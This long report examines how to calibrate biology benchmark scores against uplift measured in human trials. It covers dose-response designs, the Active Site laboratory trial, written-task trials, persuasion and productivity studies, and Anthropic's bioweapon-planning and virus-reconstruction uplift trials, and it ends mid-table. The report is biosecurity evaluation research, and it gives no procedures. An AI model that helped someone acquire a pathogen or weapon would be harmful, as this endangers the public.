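# Calibrating biology benchmark scores against measured human uplift: how to design a dose-response study

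## What the calibration is for and what it must connect

A biology benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that an AI model works through without a human partner. The model's result is its benchmark score. Uplift is how much better people perform with an AI model than people who have only the internet and other ordinary tools. Calibrating benchmark scores against uplift means finding out by experiment how much uplift goes with a given score, so that a new model's score can help predict uplift before anyone has run a trial with that model.

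Most of the interest in this calibration comes from biosecurity. Developers and governments worry that a capable model could help someone with little training to produce a dangerous pathogen, though the same help would also speed up ordinary research. Both effects depend on what people can do with a model, but most of the evidence available in time for a decision is about what the model can do alone.

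### Two kinds of measurement

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of practical questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments, some with images. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used a format where the model must select all the correct statements, and no others, from a list of four to ten. Blind guessing therefore succeeds about one time in sixteen on a four-statement question and almost never on a ten-statement one. Experts scored about 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resource except AI models and colleagues.

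LAB-Bench is broader. Its multiple-choice questions test whether a model can find facts in papers, and they also cover figures and tables, biological databases, DNA sequences, cloning plans and faulty protocols. In the protocol questions, the writers added an error, and the model has to find what would explain the bad result. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) concede in *LABBench2*, a harder successor, that the original used multiple choice to make grading easier and that some of its set-ups were unrealistic, such as showing a figure without the paper around it.

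The main advantage of benchmarks is that researchers can reuse them. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models through eight benchmarks, ten times each, which no one could do with human participants.

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms, and compare how the arms do on the same tasks. At least one arm has access to an AI model, which the control arm lacks. The control arm usually has internet access, because someone without a chatbot could still use a search engine, and the measured uplift should exclude what search already provides. People who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than people who don't, and random assignment balances such differences across the arms on average.

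*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, organised by the research group Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, including cell culture and molecular cloning. The control arm could search the web, watch YouTube and read forums, but the team blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. Each task had a measurable success criterion, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm had produced them.

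Researchers can express uplift as a difference or as a ratio. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio *U* = *H*<sub>AI</sub> / *H*, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. On the VCT questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI models scored 27.7% and novices without them 5.1%, a ratio of 5.4 and a difference of 22.6 percentage points. These figures come from only ten participants, who alternated between the two conditions. The two measures can give very different impressions. If a model raises the success rate on a task from 1% to 2%, the ratio is 2, but the difference is only one percentage point and almost everyone still fails.

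### Why neither is enough

Developers can run a benchmark within days of finishing a model, but a trial takes far longer. Preparing the Active Site trial took a four-person team more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Luca Righetti of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was a senior author of the trial and wrote afterwards that companies typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and a release decision. Money is less of a problem than one might expect, since Righetti puts the trial at $1.9 million and the creation of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million.

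Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the resulting lag in medicine. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, they compared each study's publication date with the release date of the newest model it named. The median gap was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints. They attribute the trials' lag mostly to the choice of model rather than to the slowness of trials. About 62% of the randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had already discontinued, and trials of current families lagged no more than other kinds of study, although there were only 22 such trials. A designer can therefore avoid part of the lag by choosing the newest model at registration, or by treating the model as a replaceable part of the trial. The rest is harder to remove. The last session of the Active Site trial was in August 2025 and the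 results appeared in February 2026, by which time the models tested were no longer the best available.

For a while this delay mattered less, because a low benchmark score was informative on its own. A model that troubleshoots worse than a virologist is unlikely to be able to replace a virologist's advice. That argument no longer works for most of these tests. Justen found that the top score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold between late 2022 and April 2025, and that OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's score on the same part as 52%, compared with 21.1% for experts, which tied it for third place among 13 models.

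A score above the experts' does not establish that novices with the model can do an expert's work. In the Active Site trial, models of roughly o3's generation made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core sequence of tasks. This leaves developers with a gap in the evidence. In its September 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical weapons. The company assumes that its model can, and applies safeguards accordingly.

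### Dose and response

Dose-ranging trials are a standard way for drug developers to connect a quantity they control, the dose, to an outcome they care about. They randomly assign patients to a placebo or one of several doses, then plot the outcome against the dose. The curve shows where the effect begins, how steeply it rises and where it levels off, and developers can use it to estimate the effect of doses that no patient took.

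The same design carries over to AI if different arms receive models of different capability. The dose is then the capability of the model that a participant has, read from benchmark scores, and the response is the uplift at that dose. Suppose that people with a model of score *s* succeed at a rate *p*(*s*), and people in the control arm at a rate *p*<sub>0</sub>. Measured as a difference, the response is

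*r*(*s*) = *p*(*s*) − *p*<sub>0</sub>.

Researchers fit the calibration curve through several such points and use it to predict uplift, with a stated error, from a benchmark score. The analogy with drugs is imperfect. Unlike a dose in milligrams, the dose here depends on which benchmark is used to measure it. There is also no placebo for an AI model, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so participants always know which arm they are in, which may make them try harder or give up sooner.

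In the literature, "dose" sometimes also means how much a participant uses the model. Hong and colleagues found that participants who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and wrote that this "argues against a simple dose-response relationship". This doesn't show whether a more capable model would have produced more uplift, because everyone in that arm had access to the same models. It is also weak evidence about the effect of using a model more, because participants decided for themselves how much to ask, and people who are stuck may well ask more than people whose cells are thriving.

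### From the score to the uplift

A model helps a user succeed only if it knows something useful, the user asks for it, the model answers, and the user understands the answer and acts on it.

A benchmark measures what the model knows but not how well users ask questions, because experts have already written precise questions in technical language. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which follow-up questions to ask, and 40% of participants with AI models never uploaded an image, though a photograph can be useful when an experiment fails. The model's answers to users can also differ from what its benchmark score would suggest. In the cloning task, the models frequently gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. A model may also refuse to answer, although the Active Site team used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

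A trial with written tasks, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, measures performance later, after the user has understood an answer (or failed to) and submitted a response. Accuracy can fall a lot between the model's answer and the user's. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and novices using models scored 42.2%. On a test of molecular biology methods, the figures were 49.2% and 25.3%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored higher than the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%.

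Part of the loss comes from errors that users miss. Anthropic reports that testers of Mythos 5.1 who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its mistakes, while others carried the mistakes into their plans. A benchmark that scores single answers cannot measure this effect, because no user has to decide whether to believe the answers.

Only a laboratory trial measures the result after the user has acted. That result depends partly on manual skill, which text may be a poor way to teach. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

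A calibration curve links the model's answers directly to users' actions and treats everything in between as part of the fitted relation. This makes it practical but fragile because, as Righetti notes, a trial measures the model's capability and the participants' ability to use it together. If people get better at asking, uplift can rise while every benchmark score stays the same. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the AI alone on the same tasks, alongside people alone and people with AI, which would help a designer see where losses occur between answer and action. This is easy enough for written tasks, but a language model can't do physical laboratory work by itself, so a benchmark has to replace the AI-alone condition there.

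### What a curve would help to decide

One use of the calibration is to decide when a new trial is worth running. Anthropic already skips uplift trials for some models that do not push the frontier, because it considers the results unlikely to change its risk assessment. A dose-response curve would let a developer replace this informal judgement about dose and response with an openly stated rule, such as running a trial when a model scores outside the range that earlier trials covered. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores and reserving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a threshold. Righetti would run trials about twice a year and use them to validate the benchmarks that developers rely on in between.

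There is pressure to rely on automated tests alone. The *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.1, warns that slow evaluations by human experts may become impractical or outdated as models improve faster, and calls for new automated ones. Better automated tests would help, but someone would still have to measure how their scores relate to human uplift.

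A calibration curve could also help a developer decide when to start building safeguards. Righetti separates this date from the date when the safeguards must work reliably. Classifiers probably take months to develop, so work has to start well before a trial shows an urgent need. The curve can help only if someone has decided beforehand how much uplift is too much. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that even a randomised trial is difficult to interpret without a threshold set in advance. Less error is tolerable if anyone may download the model's weights, because the company cannot recall them, whereas it can tighten the safeguards on a model that it hosts itself.

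A developer who already assumes the worst seems to have little use for a curve when deciding whether to have safeguards at all. The curve matters more to developers who have not yet built safeguards, to anyone considering a release of weights, and to a company asked to show that its restrictions on legitimate biologists are still worth the inconvenience.

The most basic use of the calibration is to interpret a new score. Suppose the next model scores 60% on the VCT, where the last one scored 52%. The extra eight points may add nothing to what novices can do if they are limited mainly by their manual skill, but the gain could be considerable if they are limited by bad advice. The slope of the curve around those scores would help distinguish these cases, provided its error is small enough.

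Whoever sets out to build such a curve has four questions to answer:

- **Which scores?** The same models do 26 to 46 percentage points worse on LABBench2 than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench, so a model has no dose until the designer has fixed a scale.
- **Which tasks?** Answering a question, writing a plan and keeping cells alive place different demands on the user, and a model may help with one far more than another.
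- **Which models and people?** Participants in the Active Site trial could switch freely among models from three companies, which leaves their arm without a single dose. The trial admitted people with up to two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, while Gupta and colleagues required their biology novices to have passed at least one college-level course or its equivalent.
- **How long does the result last?** Users keep learning, and other companies may need months to build tools around a model, so the uplift from that model can change after its release even if its score does not.

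## Proposals for a joint measurement, and fields that have tried one

Two proposals from early 2026, one from academic researchers and one from an organiser of the Active Site trial, describe how benchmarks and uplift trials could be used together. Neither is a complete study design. Researchers outside biology have gone further by giving people models with different levels of capability and measuring how the results changed, though mostly without using benchmark scores.

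### Forecasting uplift from several benchmarks

To avoid a new trial for every release, Vaccaro and colleagues would reuse the trials of older models by fitting a regression of the form

*U* ~ β<sub>1</sub>*BM*<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>*BM*<sub>2</sub> + … + β<sub>n</sub>*BM*<sub>n</sub>.

Here *U* is the uplift ratio from a human trial and each *BM* is the model's score on a public benchmark. Each β is the change in *U* when the corresponding benchmark score rises by one point and the other scores stay the same. If β<sub>1</sub> were 0.05, for example, ten extra points on the first benchmark would raise the forecast ratio by 0.5.

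Developers would use these forecasts for new minor versions of a model and run human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast exceeds a preset threshold. The benchmarks would depend on the risk. For biology, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest combining graduate-level biology exams with tests of how reliably a model follows instructions. They also hope the method will encourage people to build benchmarks that predict uplift well.

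The biggest gap in their proposal is that they do not say how many models the regression needs. Each model in a trial supplies one data point, however many participants use it. A regression on three benchmarks has four coefficients to estimate, including the constant. It would fit four models perfectly whether or not the benchmarks predict uplift, and a fifth model would leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the error. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, as Righetti notes. When they do, the regression cannot separate their effects, and the forecast could be badly wrong for a model that does unusually well on only one benchmark.

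The straight-line form is also a strong assumption, because it implies that ten extra points add as much uplift at the bottom of a benchmark as at the top. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so uplift cannot keep rising in a straight line. The ratio also becomes infinite if nobody in the control arm succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning of a new capability, but a regression cannot include an infinite value.

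Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to share forecasting models with uncertainty estimates, but give no method for calculating the uncertainty. The rule for starting a trial makes this omission more serious. A forecast that is too high may trigger a trial, which will correct it, but one that is too low leads to no trial, so only a spot check would reveal the error. They do not say how often developers should make spot checks or how to choose which models to check.

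They want funders to create dedicated programmes for uplift research, with small, fast grants for urgent cases. They also want government AI safety institutes to run shared forecasting models. It is still unclear who would pay for the series of trials that the regression needs before it can forecast anything.

### Trials on a regular schedule

In February 2026, Righetti proposed validating benchmarks with trials about twice a year, and more often later. Each trial would test several models together, which is efficient because most costs are fixed, so adding a model is fairly simple once the organisers have recruited participants.

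In a footnote, Righetti also imagines a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. The organisers would keep recruiting people and observe how they perform as new models come out, so nobody would have to wait for the next trial to begin. However, a rise in success from one month to the next could come from better models or from users who have become better at using them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that regular repeats of its trial would help track both kinds of change. To tell them apart, a continuous trial would have to keep giving some new participants an older model.

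The proposal applies only where developers can at least partly reverse a release, as they can with a model they host themselves. A few months of higher risk may then be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but Righetti accepts that this reasoning fails when too much is at stake between trials.

Righetti does not explain what validating a benchmark would involve. If each trial compared three models, a useless benchmark would still rank them in the same order as the trial one time in six. A stricter check would compare the size of each gain with a prediction, but that requires a curve and a tolerance for error, and the proposal has neither. Two trials a year with three models each would yield six data points annually, so it would take almost three years to reach 17, the number of models in the largest persuasion study discussed below.

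Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool money to fund the trials, or that government institutes could fund and run them, but sees a shortage of skilled staff as the main barrier.

### Whether results from different trials belong on one curve

The two proposals would fit together well, since regular trials could supply the data for a regression, but only if the trials measure the same thing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer-based analyses and laboratory trials, and against extrapolating from a single benchmark or group of users. It recommends measuring separately how well people find information, plan experiments, troubleshoot, carry out physical work and recover from failure. That would mean several curves, each with its own data. It adds that well-equipped groups may gain less in relative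 terms because they can already do so much, but that even a modest gain by such a group could matter more.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, gives similar advice. It recommends keeping the model version fixed during a trial and treating any single study as evidence about one configuration of model, task and users. It also reports that organisations define uplift differently. OpenAI, for instance, has used the word for changes in a model's own performance from one version to the next. Anyone pooling published figures would have to check which definition each one uses.

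Pooling also depends on access. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that only Anthropic currently runs uplift trials with biology experts, that these trials follow no common standard, and that outsiders cannot replicate them.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the whole project. After trying out its protocol on volunteers, the paper concludes that seeking statistical power or formal hypothesis tests "does not make sense for uplift studies". It favours a detailed description of how AI changes people's behaviour, arguing that regulators do not currently face a go/no-go decision that needs one unambiguous answer. The objection is fair for yes/no tests, which discard much of what a trial can reveal. But a calibration curve estimates the size of an effect, and a developer deciding whether to release a model's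 weights does face a go/no-go decision. Detailed observation would still help explain why a particular model falls far from the curve.

### Experiments with models of graded capability

The closest precedents for a dose-response study come from economics, political science and software engineering. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned professional translators to one of 13 language models or to none. Merali (2025), a sequel with the same main title, repeated the design with consultants, data analysts and managers.

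Two studies were about political persuasion. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) asked people for their opinions after they had read a short message from a model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), including researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used live conversations instead. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had programmers work with models of different strength.

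| Study | Participants | Models compared | Measure of capability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merali, translators | 300 | 13 | Training compute | Time, grade, earnings |
| Merali, office professionals | More than 500 | 13 | Release date, training compute | Time, grade, earnings |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, messages | 25,982 US adults | 24 | Number of parameters | Change in opinion |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations | 76,977 UK adults | 17 | Training compute | Change in opinion |
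| Mozannar and colleagues, programmers | 243, mostly students | 7 | Score on HumanEval | Time, tasks completed |

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. More of either usually makes a model more capable, but neither is a benchmark score. Only Mozannar and colleagues chose their models by benchmark performance, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They compared the models with one another but did not fit a curve.

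### How much people gained from better models

Translators working with any model finished a text in 414 seconds on average, compared with 601 seconds in the control arm. For each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, Merali found that the time fell by 12.3%, the grade rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and earnings per minute, including bonuses for good work, rose by 16.1%.

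Slower translators benefited much more from the better models. Merali split the translators into a slower and a faster half based on how quickly they translated a first text without AI. A tenfold increase in compute reduced the slower half's time by 21.1% but the faster half's by only 4.9%. The slope therefore depends on who takes part, and a curve from beginners could greatly overstate what experts would gain. The texts took only about ten minutes each, so the trial also provides little evidence about longer projects.

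The results for office professionals are harder to interpret. Merali reports that they needed about 8% less time for each year of model progress, measured by release date. However, this figure mixes the benefit of having any model with the benefit of having a better one, because the regression includes the control arm and gives it a release date of zero months, on a scale that begins with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. If all 13 models saved the same amount of time, the fitted line would still slope downwards, because the control arm would have the longest times at the earliest date.

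Merali's regression on training compute avoids this problem because it leaves out the control arm. It gives about 6% less time per tenfold increase in compute, but the estimate is very uncertain (*p* ≈ 0.31). Its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 16% less time to 6% more. That interval includes both zero and the 12.3% reduction from the translator trial, so the two trials don't contradict each other. There may have been little time saved for compute to explain, since professionals with a model finished only about 143 seconds sooner on tasks of roughly 25 minutes, and that difference was not statistically significant.

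Programmers' gains in speed seemed to level off as benchmark scores rose. The larger of two CodeLlama models scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the smaller one, and people who used it through a chat window finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama, but its users were only 8.3% faster. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that higher benchmark scores may bring no practical benefit beyond a certain point.

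Their data are compatible with this but too limited to establish it. Each condition with a model had only about 25 to 35 people. The 95% interval for the first gain, 2.8% to 38.7%, overlaps heavily with the interval for the second, −11.2% to 24.6%. GPT-4o brought no significant improvement over GPT-3.5, but the team added it later, outside the original random assignment. The arms also differed in speed as well as capability, since the larger CodeLlama took about ten seconds to reply and the smaller one and GPT-3.5 took about five. Nobody could search the web, so the control arm was weaker than the one that defines uplift in biology.

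The persuasion studies had far more participants and produced tighter estimates. In the conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how far each model shifted opinions compared with a control arm, then regressed these effects on the logarithm of training compute. The shift grew by 1.59 percentage points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13) for each tenfold increase in compute. They also fitted a flexible curve, but it did not predict better than a straight line when they tested both by leaving out one result at a time.

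The slope depended on post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. When the team gave open models identical post-training, the slope was 1.83 points. For models post-trained by their developers, it was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). Two versions of GPT-4o with roughly equal compute differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, more than the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

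This makes compute a poor measure of dose at the frontier. A benchmark score should be a better measure because it also reflects post-training, but only if the benchmark tests the right ability. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o was 12.5 percentage points less accurate in its claims, so a test of factual accuracy would have ranked the two versions in the wrong order for persuasiveness.

The earlier study, on written messages, shows what happens when a score reaches its maximum. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of model size, or about 2.9 points for a tenfold increase. In an unplanned analysis, they scored the models on whether their messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned position. After they adjusted for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion.

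The relation between score and persuasion was strongly nonlinear. Models that scored 2 points or fewer out of 3 were not persuasive at all, and persuasion climbed steeply between 2.5 and 3. The best models already had full marks, so the score could not distinguish them from better successors. The authors inferred that the persuasiveness of written messages was close to a ceiling. A year later, their study of conversations still found gains from larger models, so a ceiling in one format need not apply to another.

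### When a better model did not help its user

Merali's trial with office professionals contains the clearest example of model improvements that did not improve users' results. Expert graders also marked answers that the models had produced alone. On analysis and writing tasks, a tenfold increase in compute raised the models' own grade by 0.51 points out of 7, and the strongest models averaged more than 6. People who used a model averaged about 4.35 regardless of which one they had, compared with 3.52 for people without AI. Working with a person therefore raised the grades of weak models but lowered those of strong ones, even though participants received double pay for a grade of 5 or higher.

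The slope for people with models was −0.03 points per tenfold increase. The gap between this and the models' own slope is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The calculation treats every submission as independent, so it somewhat overstates the certainty.

Merali concludes that people edit good drafts down towards their own level. Poor prompting could produce the same result, since participants may never have seen answers as good as those the researchers obtained. A trial would need to examine the chat logs to separate these explanations. They call for different remedies, since training in prompting would not help someone who makes a correct answer worse by rewriting it.

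The type of task mattered too. Access to a model raised total earnings by $1.58 per minute on analysis and writing tasks, but by only $0.34 per minute on tasks that required actions outside the chat, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants had a plain text interface with few tools, which may account for part of the difference. Laboratory work involves far more action outside the chat than these tasks did.

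The programming trial offers some evidence that scores do not carry over best to human tasks that closely resemble the benchmark. It included algorithmic problems from HumanEval, and programmers with AI took 11.4% longer on these than the control arm, whereas they were 26.3% faster at manipulating data. Mozannar and colleagues regard the differences between task types as only suggestive. They also found that users' reactions were a poor guide to performance. Programmers accepted fewer autocomplete suggestions from the larger CodeLlama than from the smaller one, although the larger model saved them more time.

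In a medical trial of three models, Bean and colleagues (2026) studied 1,298 members of the public who worked through ten scenarios. Du, Paluch and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in the revised text of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*. People with a model were no better than the control arm at deciding what kind of care to seek, and they were worse at identifying relevant conditions, although the models did well alone. Information got lost between the user and the model, and people had trouble using the suggestions they received. The trial shows that a model can score well without helping its users, but the decisions were simulated, and comparing people with and without AI does not give a slope for uplift against score.

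Medical training does not necessarily solve the problem. Du and colleagues also describe a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which access to a model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, though the model again performed strongly on its own.

Most of these obstacles do not arise in persuasion, because the people being persuaded do not have to know what to ask, judge whether the answer is correct or act on it. That may help explain why persuasiveness rises so regularly with model size, and it is a reason not to assume that uplift in biology will rise as regularly.

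### What slopes of this size would mean for biology

Better models produce measurable gains in some settings, but these are small compared with the gain from having a model at all. Translators saved 31% of their time with the average model and 12.3% for each tenfold increase in compute. The persuasion conversations shifted opinions by 9.4 points on average, about six times the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. The difference between two neighbouring frontier models in a biology trial would probably be similarly small. The Active Site trial, with 153 people, could not establish even that having a model affected its main outcome.

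Including much weaker models would make a slope easier to detect, but that slope could have little to do with differences between current models. In the study of written messages, much of the apparent benefit of model size came from larger models' ability to write coherently and stay on topic. A biology trial that included an equally weak model might find a steep curve for a similar reason.

The choice of outcome also affects whether a curve appears. Programmers with the better models finished individual tasks sooner, but they did not complete significantly more of them in the 35 minutes available. A biology trial could miss a real gain in speed if it counted only completed experiments, or find a gain that never led to a working result if it measured only speed.

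## What existing biology trials can supply

Using finished trials to build a calibration curve would save the cost of running new ones, but each point on the curve needs both an uplift measured against a control arm and a benchmark score for the model that produced it. The two most detailed public trials with novices measured uplift carefully, but participants could use several models, so their results can't be matched to a single model's benchmark score. Anthropic names the model behind each result in its trials, but the trials are thinly documented.

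### The Active Site trial

The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the arm with AI models and 76 to the control arm. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, but 84% scored 10 or less out of 30 on a survey of laboratory experience. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. They had a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials that included some irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

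The success rates below come from Hong and colleagues and from a summary by Active Site.

| Task | What counted as success | With models | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | Accurate and consistent volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | Cells kept alive over three generations | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | Two pieces of DNA that match the given sequences | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | A set quantity of a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
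| RNA quantification | A measurement within a factor of two of the true value | 10% | 7% |
| Core sequence | Cell culture, cloning and virus production | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four participants with models and five without completed the core sequence, the trial's main outcome. Chance differences in one or two participants' results could have reversed that order. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial could not distinguish a large benefit from a large loss on this outcome.

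Cell culture gave the clearest sign of a benefit. Participants with models had a success rate 13.6 percentage points higher (*p* = 0.059) and succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (*p* = 0.025). Leaving out people who stop attending can bias a comparison, although the numbers left out here were almost equal, 13 with models and 12 without. A bigger reason for caution is that cell culture was one of several secondary outcomes, and the team did not correct for testing them all.

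To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis they chose after the trial. The model allows for differences in the tasks' difficulty and the participants' skill, and uses the result on each task to inform the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind that nobody in the trial had attempted, they predicted that access to the AI models would multiply the success rate by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

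The same analysis, which also uses data from the other tasks, puts the ratio for the core sequence at 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.4 quoted in Active Site's summary. The trial therefore gives three ratios that could be plotted: this estimate, the observed ratio for the core sequence (0.79), and the predicted ratio for a new task (1.42). The designer should choose between them based on what the curve is meant to predict, before seeing which ratio lies closest to it.

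The evidence linking the amount of model use to success is also imprecise. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Hong and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.39 for the link between heavier use and success at cell culture, where the odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The link was not significant. The interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with no association and with a fairly strong one.

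Participants' opinions would be a poor measure of uplift. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

### The trial with written and coding tasks

Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices in two groups. Ten, mostly with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, alternated between conditions and answered written questions over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each to one condition, usually for a single long task. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

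Overall, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper's abstract describes these novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the ratio of success rates is about 3.4. Active Site's 1.42 is also a ratio of success rates, so plotting 4.16 beside it would exaggerate the gap between the trials.

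The benefit varied widely by task. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions, scores rose from 10.4% without models to 41.3% with them. On one coding task they rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, while on another nobody in either group scored. On Long-Form Virology, a multi-step design problem, people with models did slightly worse (53.4%) than people without them (58.2%). Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given every participant the key research paper, which left the models with less to add. Uplift therefore depends on what the control arm has, and two trials with different control arms may give different results even if they use the same model.

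Models alone often beat the novices using them, as in the earlier results for LAB-Bench and molecular biology methods. Part of the gap may come from comparing novices with the best of several models, which they could not have identified in advance. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, assisted novices scored about the same as the average model (41.3% against 41.1%). But novices also seem to have made poor use of good answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and 83% of participants with models tried to check what the models told them.

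The comparison with models alone is unreliable for Long-Form Virology. Two of the four models refused most or all of the questions, and the researchers counted each refusal as zero, so the scores reflect refusals as well as ability. The instructions for human participants also accidentally left out a requirement worth three of the ten marking criteria in one part.

This trial is also limited as a source for a dose-response curve because its human tasks are benchmark questions. If a designer used VCT scores to predict how much models help novices on the VCT, the same questions would determine both the dose and the response. A close fit would show that people can pass on a model's answers, but not that the score predicts success at other tasks.

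### Why a menu of models gives no dose

Participants in the Active Site trial could initially choose among several OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4 family), Google's Gemini 2.5, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The team added GPT-5 on 7 August and Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Zhang and colleagues offered a similar choice and added Opus 4 halfway through their trial. About 11% of their participants used it, with no significant effect on the results.

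Giving participants a choice of models makes sense for the question these trials asked. People seeking help in real life can switch models or check one against another, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to reproduce that. For calibration, however, it means that the measured uplift comes from a changing mixture of models.

One possible fix is to average the models' benchmark scores, weighted by how much participants used each model. In the Active Site trial, OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the tokens, Gemini 2.5 for 32.6% and Claude for 25.7%. But OpenAI's share combines models of very different strength, and weighting by tokens gives a wordy model more weight than a concise one. Participants may also have switched models when they got stuck, so the shares may partly reflect how hard they found the work.

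The average benchmark score of the models used in a trial arm can mislead, even with perfect records of use. Suppose uplift is close to zero up to a score of 40% and rises steeply above it. If half of the participants use a model that scores 20% and half use one that scores 60%, the average score is 40%, yet the second half may gain a lot. If everyone used a model that scores 40%, the average would be the same, but participants would gain almost nothing.

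The mixture of models also differed between tasks in the same trial, and a single score for the whole trial would hide this difference. Half of the participants with model access had succeeded at cell culture about 31 days after the team released that task, before GPT-5 was available. RNA quantification opened much later, and GPT-5 was available for 12 of the 17 sessions in which participants could attempt it.

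A menu can still put limits on a curve. Suppose that uplift never falls as the score rises, and that people gain nothing extra from combining models or lose anything by having to choose. Then the uplift *R* from a menu must lie between the uplift from its weakest model and the uplift from its strongest:

*r*(*s*<sub>min</sub>) ≤ *R* ≤ *r*(*s*<sub>max</sub>).

This holds even though participants chose their own models, because each person's result lies between the results they would have achieved with the weakest and strongest models. On the VCT, novices with models scored 22.6 points higher, so the strongest available model should add at least that much, apart from sampling error. The Active Site result provides little information about the strongest model, because its upper limit of 2.62 applies to the weakest. That limit is evidence against a curve that predicts a threefold gain from every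 available model, but not against one that predicts a threefold gain from the strongest.

Both assumptions could fail. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about half of the participants with access to models expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, so having several models may sometimes hurt performance. Comparing answers can also expose an error that a user of one model would miss.

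### Anthropic's series

Anthropic has come closest to running a graded series, since its published results give a separate ratio for each model. In some trials, participants drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues describe these trials as tests of novices. In another, participants worked on reconstructing a virus and received a score for their protocols. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes the virus trials as tests of experts.

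Vaccaro and colleagues collected the uplift ratios below from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The entries for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

| Trial or assessment | Model | Result | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
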